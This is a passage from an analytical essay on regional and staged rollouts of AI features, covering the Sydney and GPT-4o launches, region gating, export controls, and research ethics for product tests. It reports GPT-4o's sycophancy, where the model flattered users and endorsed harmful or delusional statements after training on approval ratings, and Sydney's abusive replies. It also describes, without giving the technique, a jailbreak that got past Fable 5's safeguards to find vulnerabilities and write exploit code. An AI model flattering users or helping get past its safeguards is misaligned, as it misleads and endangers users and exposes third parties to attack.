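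Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, told Roose after his conversation with Sydney that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had already released the chatbot to the public in India, and a member of the public had discovered the problem.

Microsoft's first remedy was a simple limit on the number of exchanges in a conversation, after it found that very long conversations could confuse the model. If engineers had investigated the November complaint, they might have had that limit ready for the launch. The company's overall figures would not have alerted them to the problem. Microsoft reported a 77% approval rate in the first week of the preview, which had testers in more than 169 countries. Most people were asking Bing ordinary questions and getting useful answers, so abusive replies to a few users would hardly have changed that rate.

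### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The test was not regional, but OpenAI has described its decision to launch in more detail than Microsoft has described either of its own. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or in danger. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

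OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to training. After a model has learned from example answers, OpenAI has it write many responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

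The company then ran automated tests of the updated model's abilities and behaviour, and the results looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Specialists in the model's behaviour also talked to it at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. Finally, the new version did well in an A/B test, which compared the ratings, preferences and habits of a small number of users who had it with those of people using the old one.

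The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it. A model that has learned to win approval will get good ratings, so testing on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the new version. CrowdStrike's automatic check had a similar flaw because it was based on the same wrong assumption as the faulty update.

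OpenAI chose the users' ratings over the testers' unease. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its monitoring had made the problem of flattery clear. That night it rewrote the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

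OpenAI has since called the launch "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison, who had also written about the Sydney thread, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is easier to see afterwards, because testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine, and a company that cancelled a launch for every doubt would release very little. But OpenAI could have postponed this one for a week and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them, which might have taken only ten long conversations about personal problems.

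If OpenAI had released the update in one country first, the ratings there would probably have been just as good, but users could have compared their experiences more easily. People in a random test are scattered and may not know that they have a different version, so someone who gets strange flattery has nobody to compare it with. If everyone in New Zealand had received the update, friends would have shown one another their conversations and journalists might have written about them. OpenAI would then have had complaints to weigh against the ratings, if it had waited long enough to read them.

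### Four steps from a fault to a delay

An early test prevents harm elsewhere only if the fault appears during the test, someone reports it, the report reaches a person who can stop the launch, and that person does so. Each case broke down at a different point:

| | XiaoIce and Tay | Sydney | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the fault appear early? | Not in China, as far as is known | Yes, in India | Yes |
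| Did someone report it? | There was nothing to report | Yes, on a public forum | Only vaguely, by expert testers |
| Did the report reach someone with authority? | – | Apparently not from the forum, possibly by other routes | Yes |
| Did that person delay the launch? | – | No | No |

These three cases are well known because the launches went badly. Outsiders seldom hear about it when a regional test leads a company to fix a fault quietly, and Microsoft may well have corrected other problems it found in India. The cases can therefore show how companies fail to act on a warning, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

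Warnings are easy to lose because four steps must all succeed. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding once the step before it has, the chance that all four succeed is about 41% (0.8⁴). A single weak step can reduce that chance much further. If three steps succeed 90% of the time but only 20% of reports reach someone with authority, the test leads to a delay in about 15% of cases. Making the other three steps perfect would raise that only to 20%, while getting 60% of reports to someone with authority would raise it to 44%. Companies usually respond to a missed fault by testing on more people, which mostly improves the first step and would not have helped the user in India.

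OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. The last promise will be the hardest to keep, because someone will have to hold back a product that users appeared to like in testing.

A company can test in advance whether complaints from the first region reach the person who decides on the wider release. An employee there could post a realistic complaint through the ordinary support channel, in the local language, and time how long it takes to arrive. If it never arrives, the company has found a fault in its rollout without anyone being hurt. The company could also let any of several named reviewers postpone the next stage by three days without having to prove there is a problem.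 A false alarm would then delay the next stage by three days, and a tester with a vague sense that something was wrong would have time to investigate.

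## Can an AI feature be kept inside a border?

A pause between stages protects people in the waiting countries only if the feature can't already affect them. The company has to stop people in those countries from using it and consider whether people in the first region could use it to hurt somebody abroad. Even if a company confined a hacking tool perfectly to New Zealand, a criminal in Auckland could still use it to break into a hospital's computers in Lyon.

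### Harm to users, neighbours and strangers

Releasing by region works best against harms to the person using the feature. If some users of a companion chatbot come to depend on it so heavily that they withdraw from their friends, nearly all of them will live in the first region, because nearly all users do. If signs of heightened emotional attachment were as common as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, about 450 people would show them in a first region with 300,000 weekly users, compared with 1.2 million if the developer gave the chatbot to 800 million people at once. Releasing by region doesn't make the chatbot safer for those 450 people, though, and dependence may develop too slowly to be noticed before the developer expands to other regions.

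Other harms affect people around the user. A pupil might use an image generator to humiliate a classmate, or a landlord might use an agent to send tenants large numbers of legal threats. Most of the victims will live in the first region too, since people mostly quarrel and do business with those nearby. But many relationships cross borders, and a man in Dubai could use the same image generator to harass a former partner in Manila.

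Limiting a model to one country reduces the number of people who can easily use it for a cyberattack, but every bank and hospital in the world remains a possible target. For the most damaging attacks, one capable group with access may be enough. Suppose 20 criminal groups around the world want the model, and region gating has an 80% chance of keeping out each one. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰). Even if the gate has a 95% chance of stopping each group, that figure is still 64%. The real odds are probably worse, because the groups that could do the most damage are also likely to be the best at getting past a gate.

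A regional gate is more useful against petty crime, where the damage rises with the number of offenders. If it keeps out half the small-time scammers, there will be fewer scams. A limited release can also give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before more attackers get the model. But a company that wants this benefit should give early access to selected defenders, wherever they live, rather than to a whole country.

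Accidents can also spread across borders. If a coding agent in the first region adds a security flaw to a popular software library, the flaw will reach every country where programmers install the library. A single agent may also create several of these risks, for example by sending its user's savings to the wrong account and helping a stranger write convincing scam messages in Portuguese. The company therefore has to ask who each of the feature's abilities could hurt.

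### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Access returned in late April after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. For about four weeks, people in Italy couldn't openly use a product that was available in France and Austria, so researchers could study how they reacted.

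*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 programmers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, using public, timestamped records of work on open projects from the website GitHub. It covered the Monday and Tuesday before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the Monday and Tuesday after it. The main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can download. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4%. The gap had closed by the middle of the week, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no clear change. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that people had lost time looking for ways around the ban.

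That result is fragile. The usual margin of error puts the true fall anywhere from about 10% to 90%, and the same programmers' total activity on GitHub didn't drop. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced the earlier paper with an analysis of more than 36,000 users, adding Spain to the comparison and covering four working days on each side of the ban. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Less experienced programmers became slightly more productive, perhaps because ChatGPT's coding mistakes had been slowing them down. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate analysis of the ban, estimated that Italian users' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The three results use different samples and measures, but together they make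 a large loss of output unlikely.

The evidence that people tried to get around the ban is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky used figures from other EU countries to predict what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs) were 52 points above the prediction on Google's relative scale, and they averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of a harder-to-block type of connection to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher than predicted. *Beyond Code* also reports that searches for "VPN" rose during the ban and returned to their earlier level when it ended.

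None of these figures measures how many Italians reached ChatGPT. Searches faded within days, which the economists took as a sign that people had found a way in, but some may have given up or switched to another chatbot. Many employers also forbid such tools on work computers. The ban does show that people will quickly look for a way across a digital border to get back something they were using. People who have never had a feature will probably try less hard to get it, unless they want to use it for a crime.

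Evasion also weakens the comparisons that make a staged rollout informative. Suppose an AI agent adds 10 fraud reports per 100,000 people in the first region. If enough people in a waiting region gain access to the agent that it adds 2 per 100,000 there, comparing the two regions will show an effect of only 8 per 100,000. The company can check for this by looking for accounts assigned to the first region whose payment cards or phone numbers come from elsewhere. This won't identify everyone, but a sudden rise in such accounts would be a reason to distrust the comparison.

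### Why open weights have no first region

A developer can restrict open weights to certain places only through a licence, which can't stop anyone who has the file from sending it abroad. Meta's licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family, released in 2024, grants no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans may use products that others build with the models. Tencent's licence for its video generator HunyuanVideo excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. A large European company will probably respect such terms because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but a fraudster has no reason to. These licences therefore do more to limit the developer's legal risk than to prevent deliberate harm.

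Choosing who may download the weights isn't reliable either. Solaiman says researchers share files within their own circles and the developer can't fully monitor where copies go. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked after 12 days, so Stability AI could no longer decide what should happen before the next stage. Solaiman estimates that serious research into a system's social effects generally takes several weeks and sometimes years, so 12 days left little time to learn anything. People with their own copy can also disable its safety filters more easily.

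The largest models need more computing power than most people have at home, but this restricts use by money and skill rather than by location, since somebody in an excluded country can rent a powerful computer abroad. A developer should therefore treat the first download as a worldwide release. If it wants to learn from a release in one region, it has to do so before anyone can download the model, by running it on its own servers and offering access only in that region.

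### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government learned of their report.

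On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

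Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the jailbreak had alarmed the government, which had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026). Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

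In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company said it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak, so recalling a product over a narrow one would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

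By 30 June Anthropic had tested the technique further. It acknowledged that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. But every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. That seriously weakens the case for the order, because a Chinese intelligence service could have got the same help from a Chinese model. The government's better argument for caution was that only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos 5's abilities from the public, and a narrow jailbreak might lead to a broader one that nobody had found yet. But barring foreigners would not have fixed a fault in those safeguards, because Americans could have exploited it too.

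The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list. OpenAI announced the same day that it would limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The Mythos 5 exemption also covered the approved organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 remained blocked, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. That makes sense if the government trusted the approved organisations more than it trusted Fable 5's safeguards.

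On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was available again only to the approved US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

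Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The classifier addressed the fault for users in every country, which restricting access by country could not have done.

No court decided whether Lutnick had the authority to issue the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged it in court on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had consistently held that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no underlying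 technology or source code. Commerce would probably reply that foreign companies can imitate a model by training their own on large numbers of its answers, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One of the rules Lutnick cited also fit poorly, because it concerns military intelligence in particular countries and he applied it to foreigners from every country.

### Nationality is harder to check than location

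Region gating usually depends on where a user is, but Lutnick's order also depended on who the user was. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. By the letter's wording, people therefore had to be in the United States and also be citizens or permanent residents to use the models without a licence. Checking either a user's location or their passport would have given some wrong answers:

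| User | Could use the models without a licence? | Would a location check let them in? | Would a check for a US passport let them in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Chicago | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US citizen on holiday in Lisbon | No | No | Yes |
| Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco | No | Yes | No |
| Indian citizen with US permanent residence, in Houston | Yes | Yes | No |

Using both checks would still wrongly exclude the permanent resident in Houston. Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or permanent residence from each user and a fairly reliable way to tell where the user was at each login. It would also have needed to repeat the document check for permanent residents, who can lose that status.

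Claude's sign-up form doesn't ask for nationality, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic has an identity check, for which a contractor called Persona collects and stores a photo of an official document and a selfie. But the documents listed in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* include driving licences, which US states also issue to foreigners on work and student visas. The check could therefore confirm that a user was a real person with a genuine document without establishing whether the order allowed that person to use Fable 5. Anthropic also said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If it had checked them all and made one mistake per thousand, it would have misjudged hundreds of thousands.

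Many people also use a model without logging in to it. A company may build Claude into its customer-service software or let an automated agent send it requests. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised customers to find every such connection and work out which foreign employees or contractors could use the model through it. Anthropic can't see who uses the model through a customer's systems, so it would have to rely on the customer's own checks. A customer with a few dozen staff could probably finish those checks in a week, but a multinational bank with thousands of contractors would need much longer.

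Even perfect checks would control only who could ask the model questions. The R Street Institute notes that nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner. Working code is just as useful to somebody planning a cyberattack if it arrives by email. Identity checks may help more by making attackers easier to trace than by revealing their nationality, since people have more to lose if a company can link an attack to their real name.

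For Mythos 5, the government avoided most of these difficulties on 26 June by approving organisations. An approved company could let its Canadian engineers use the model, and Anthropic didn't have to check anyone's citizenship. That works for a few hundred organisations that know their staff, but not for a product offered to the general public. A company that offers the public a feature in one region has to expect some people outside the region to gain access. If a few determined outsiders could use the feature to cause serious harm, the company needs safeguards that work in every country before it releases the feature anywhere.

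## Is it fair to expose one population first?

When a company releases a feature in one country and fixes what goes wrong, people elsewhere get a safer product because people in that country took the risk first. Those early users may not know they are early. The company may also have picked their country because it is cheap and far from head office, or because its authorities apply little scrutiny. Medical researchers have faced this objection for decades, and two drug trials show why it is serious.

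### Puerto Rico and Kano

In 1956 the biologist Gregory Pincus and the gynaecologist John Rock began the first large trial of a contraceptive pill in Río Piedras, Puerto Rico. Both worked in Massachusetts, where the law banned contraception. Puerto Rico, a US territory, allowed it and had birth-control clinics and many poor women who wanted fewer children. The researchers told the women that the pill would prevent pregnancy, but not that it was experimental or that they were in a trial.

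Edris Rice-Wray, the doctor who ran the trial locally, found the pill very effective but reported that 17% of the women had side effects such as nausea, dizziness and headaches. She told Pincus that the dose caused too many side effects to be generally acceptable. Pincus and Rock attributed most of the complaints to suggestion. Later accounts say that three women died and that nobody carried out autopsies, so it is not known whether the pill caused the deaths. US regulators approved the same dose as a contraceptive in 1960, and manufacturers later reduced it to a small fraction of that amount.

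The pill met a real need in Puerto Rico, and US law did not yet require informed consent for drug trials. But the researchers did not tell the women in the trials about a risk they were taking partly for other people's benefit, and then discounted what the women told them about it.

Forty years later, Pfizer tested a new antibiotic, Trovan, during a meningitis epidemic in Kano, in northern Nigeria. It gave Trovan to 100 children and a standard antibiotic, ceftriaxone, to another 100. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group. Some survivors had brain damage or lost their sight or hearing, but meningitis often causes such damage, so these figures don't show that Trovan harmed anyone.

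The families objected to how Pfizer had run the trial. They alleged that Pfizer hadn't told them the drug was experimental or that Médecins Sans Frontières was offering a proven treatment free at the same hospital. They also alleged that Pfizer had given the comparison group too little ceftriaxone, to make Trovan look better. Pfizer replied that the dose was sufficient, that parents had agreed orally, and that the Nigerian government knew about the trial.

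A panel of Nigerian medical experts concluded that Pfizer's Trovan trial was illegal. The lead investigator had produced a letter of approval from the hospital's ethics committee, but the hospital had no such committee when the trial began. In 2009 a US appeals court let the families' claims go ahead, ruling that international law forbids medical experiments on people without their consent. Pfizer settled with Kano State that year for $75 million and with the families in 2011, without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided the facts. Memories of the trial were also one reason for the distrust that led Kano to suspend polio vaccination in 2003.

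Technology companies have created some of the same conditions as drug trials, although most AI features are less dangerous than an untested drug and people don't try a group chat out of desperation. Uber took its cars to Arizona after California demanded a permit, and one Cambodian publisher learned from the press that Facebook was testing a change on its readers. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* summarises six ethical problems that the scholar Stéphane Baele found in development experiments. Two fit these cases well: researchers may treat people as a means to someone else's ends, and may take no responsibility when an experiment hurts them.

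OpenAI's group-chat pilot is a much weaker example of unfairness. It ran in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, which are prosperous and have courts and newspapers that can hold a careless company accountable.

### What would research ethics ask of a product launch?

The Belmont Report (1979), which a US national commission wrote after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, sets out a test of fair selection. Researchers should choose people for reasons connected to the problem they are studying, not "simply because of their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability". They also shouldn't rely heavily on groups that are unlikely to benefit from the results.

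This test applies easily to product launches. A company that wants to know how its agent copes with several languages has a good reason to begin in Switzerland. A company that begins in a country because people there can't sue fails the test. Choosing a place for convenience is harder to judge. New Zealand is convenient for many companies because it is small and speaks English, but its people are not in a compromised position. The choice becomes less fair if companies make it every time, and the report warns against continually seeking out groups because they are easy to reach.

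*International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), adds two requirements for research in poor settings, including poor parts of rich countries. The research must respond to local health needs or priorities, so a study violates the guidelines if the knowledge it produces is mainly for other populations. Researchers and sponsors must also make every effort to make any resulting product available to the community as soon as possible. The guidelines note that people won't benefit unless the price is reasonable.

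An AI company would fail the first requirement if it tested a debt-collection agent in Kenya to prepare for selling it in the United States. It would have a better case for testing a Swahili voice assistant there. Although the first region already has the feature, most users can still lose access afterwards if the company offers it free while it needs test users and then charges more than they can pay. The company can also use what it learned in the first region to improve the English version instead.

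The 2024 revision of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki applies a similar rule to particularly vulnerable groups. Research on them must respond to their needs, and they must stand to benefit from it. Researchers must also weigh the harm of leaving such groups out. A company that always avoided releasing features first in poor countries would escape the charge of exploiting them, but it would learn about problems there later than problems elsewhere.

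All these documents are about research, and a product launch may not count as research. The Belmont Report defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and produce general knowledge, and practice as a professional's attempt to help a particular patient or client. A launch fits neither definition, because its main purpose is usually to sell something. The commission also declined to make policy for "social experimentation", because its problems might differ substantially from those of medical research, and left the matter to a successor.

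Unlike trial participants, users have also chosen a product they expect to enjoy, and many would be annoyed if an ethics committee delayed their access to Gemini. But some launches resemble the "seeding trials" described in the CIOMS guidelines, in which a drug company presents a study as research when its purpose is to get doctors to prescribe a new medicine. A company does much the same when it calls a launch a pilot but has no question to answer and no plan to stop.

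The distinction between research and practice also creates a bad incentive. If a company picks regions at random, records harms and publishes the results, its launch looks like research and invites demands for ethical review. If it releases the same feature carelessly and learns nothing, it can call the launch ordinary business, even though the people exposed are worse off.

### Launching everywhere is an experiment too

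The best defence of releasing features region by region is that nobody can avoid experimenting with a new technology. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls any introduction of a new technology a de facto social experiment, because even careful engineers cannot predict all of its effects. *Terracotta*, a paper about software for classroom research, similarly argues that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class exposes the pupils to the same risk as a controlled experiment would, but has no reliable way to tell whether it worked.

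Suppose an agent seriously harms one user in 10,000 during its first month, after which the company finds and fixes the fault. Launching in a region with a million users would harm about 100 people, while launching to 100 million people worldwide would harm about 10,000, including the same 100. People in the first region face the same risk either way, so going first leaves them no worse off than a worldwide launch would, and it spares about 9,900 people elsewhere. The company can also afford to be more generous to those harmed, because if putting each case right costs $2,000, it would owe about $200,000 instead of $20 million.

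But this defence works only if the company would have released the same version everywhere. Knowing that the first region is small, it may skip some testing and release a rougher agent that harms three users in 10,000. Then 300 people in the region suffer, 200 more than under a worldwide launch, and they suffer for the sake of users elsewhere. A company can check for this by asking whether it would release this version at home tomorrow. The defence also ignores a third option of spending another month testing on paid volunteers who know what they are testing.

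### Do people object to experiments as such?

In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine subjects, Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often approved of giving everyone an untested policy but disapproved of a randomised experiment to find out which of two such policies was better (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*). If launching everywhere is an experiment too, people ought to dislike it at least as much as a careful comparison.

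In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director had the steps printed on doctors' badges, and others that the director put them on posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to badges or posters and compared the results. Participants objected more to the experiment than to either policy alone, even though every patient in it would have received one of two policies that people mostly found acceptable.

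Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that the statistical analysis was wrong. Different participants had judged the badges, the posters and the experiment. Suppose 10% of people object only to badges and another 10% only to posters. Then 10% will object to each policy on its own, but 20% will object to the experiment because it includes both policies, even if nobody dislikes experiments. When they corrected for this problem, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested.

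The original researchers then ran five studies, with methods registered in advance, that asked the same people about both policies and the experiment. Some people objected to the experiment even though they would accept either policy for everyone (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*). This answers the statistical criticism but doesn't show how common the reaction is. In 2023 the behavioural scientists Nina Mazar, Christian Elbaek and Panagiotis Mitkidis argued that the aversion does not appear to generalise. The safest reading is that some people react this way in some situations.

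Even a modest aversion to experiments gives companies a reason to describe a test as a launch. Meyer argued in slides for a 2019 talk that organisations with captive audiences, such as health systems, schools and businesses, often have an ethical duty to experiment, because they otherwise impose policies without knowing their effects. This argument supports measuring a feature's effects in the first region, but it doesn't settle which region should go first, because the hospital director in the scenario assigns patients at random, while a company usually picks a country for its own reasons.

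Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website for medical researchers, suggests reducing the aversion by telling patients that nobody knows which treatment is better and asking whether they would help find out. An AI company could say something similar to users in the first region to get a feature.

### Van de Poel's conditions

If every introduction of a technology is an experiment, the question is how to run it responsibly. Van de Poel starts from a dilemma described by the technology scholar David Collingridge. People can easily change a technology early on, but by the time they know what it does to society, so much depends on it that change is hard. Prediction helps a little, but it can draw attention to dramatic and unlikely scenarios. Van de Poel therefore recommends introducing a technology gradually and correcting it along the way.

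He derives 16 conditions from four principles of medical ethics. In brief, they are:

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 1. Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks and benefits first. 2. Monitor the effects while protecting privacy. 3. Be able and willing to change or stop. 4. Contain risks as far as is reasonable. 5. Scale up deliberately, to limit harm and learn more. 6. Stay flexible and avoid getting locked in to the technology. 7. Don't weaken society's ability to recover from surprises. |
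| Do good | 8. Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits. 9. Make clear who is responsible for what. |
| Respect autonomy | 10. Inform the people in the experiment. 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. 12. Let the people in it influence how it runs. 13. Let them withdraw. |
| Be just | 14. Leave vulnerable people out, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit. 15. Share hazards and benefits fairly. 16. Make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it. |

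A regional release mainly helps with conditions 3 to 5, and doesn't by itself help with the other principles. Facebook could have met condition 5 with its Explore Feed test, which it confined to six countries and then ended. The test would still have failed condition 12, because publishers had no say in it, and condition 13, because they couldn't leave it without leaving Facebook. Meeting condition 12 also requires someone to listen to the people affected. The user in India who complained about Sydney tried to influence Microsoft's test, but apparently nobody with authority read the complaint.

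Van de Poel doesn't require proof that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody can calculate that balance for a technology they barely know. This is realistic, but it makes condition 8 easy to satisfy, since almost any company can describe a benefit it expects. Condition 11 is too hard to satisfy for minor features. If a company needed a vote in every country before adding group chats there, it would give up on most countries. The condition makes more sense for features that could seriously hurt people who never chose to use them.

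### Who can consent?

The Belmont Report says that consent needs information, comprehension and free choice. A long contract behind an "I agree" button gives users little of the first two. A short notice could do better: "This agent is new and available only in New Zealand. In our tests it sometimes paid the wrong person. We will use what happens here to decide whether to offer it elsewhere." Users would also need a way to report problems and the option to refuse the agent without losing the rest of the product.

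Tests of trivial changes, such as a different shade of blue, don't need users' consent. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication Research and Practice* notes that social media platforms don't ask users for consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests, but that the risk is usually minimal because most of these tests compare messages or formats. The Belmont Report allows researchers to hold back some details if the study couldn't work otherwise, but only if they hide no risk that is more than minimal and plan to tell people afterwards where appropriate. It says researchers should never hide a risk to get people to cooperate. An AI company could follow the same rules.

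People have less freedom to choose when someone else selects the product. An employer may adopt an AI agent for the whole office, and a clerk who distrusts it can't easily refuse. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where the condition that people can withdraw from the experiment is difficult to meet because they may have to quit their jobs to do so.

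Non-users have not agreed to anything. Some can refuse when an agent contacts them, as when a restaurant hangs up on an agent that says what it is. But a company can't identify next month's fraud victims and ask their permission. Van de Poel adds that if it could, any one person could veto a technology, however much it helped everyone else. Even willing people couldn't give fully informed consent to risks that nobody has discovered yet.

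Researchers often experiment on people without asking them. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* reports that political scientists have run field experiments without consent since at least the 1920s, when one sent voting information to some Chicago districts and not others. That long history doesn't make the practice fair, and sending people voting information imposes much less on them than exposing them to an AI agent that helps criminals.

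As a substitute for individual consent, the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed publishing the information a rational person would need and asking a group that represents people with similar interests and risks to consent for them. Van de Poel doubts that this is still consent if the group decides by majority, and prefers to call it democratic approval. He relies on his other conditions, including compensation and the right to withdraw, to stop the majority from sacrificing a few people.

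A government can allow a company to operate, set conditions and answer to voters for the result, but it can't consent to injury on behalf of a particular person. Arizona's governor welcomed Uber, but that didn't mean Elaine Herzberg, whom one of its self-driving cars killed, had accepted the risk. Governments also have their own interests, such as attracting investment, and some don't answer to voters. Pfizer argued that the Nigerian government knew about the Trovan trial, but even formal approval from the government would not have excused the company for failing to tell the parents of the children involved.

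A government's approval is worth more when it has a real choice and the expertise to assess the plan. Ten African countries volunteered for WHO's malaria vaccine pilots, and regulators in the three chosen countries examined the vaccine before authorising it. People who knew the local health system had therefore judged the plan, although this didn't settle the dispute over what parents should have been told.

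### Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi

A 2025 study in Kenya met many of these tests. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, mostly in low- and middle-income areas. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship and treat almost everything. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to look at a red warning, but they make every decision themselves.

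GPT-4o was already available around the world, so Kenya was not the first region for the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is still a useful example of how to introduce a risky use of AI in one place. Before the study, Penda tried an earlier version of the tool in 2024 and found no harmful advice in 100 random cases. Its staff then tried to make the new version fail before any clinician used it with patients.

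From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 106 clinicians and a stated total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. During the first month, Penda found that the tool became too slow when many clinicians used it at once, and fixed this. The main results come from the seven weeks after that. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes from a random sample of visits:

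| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits for each error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

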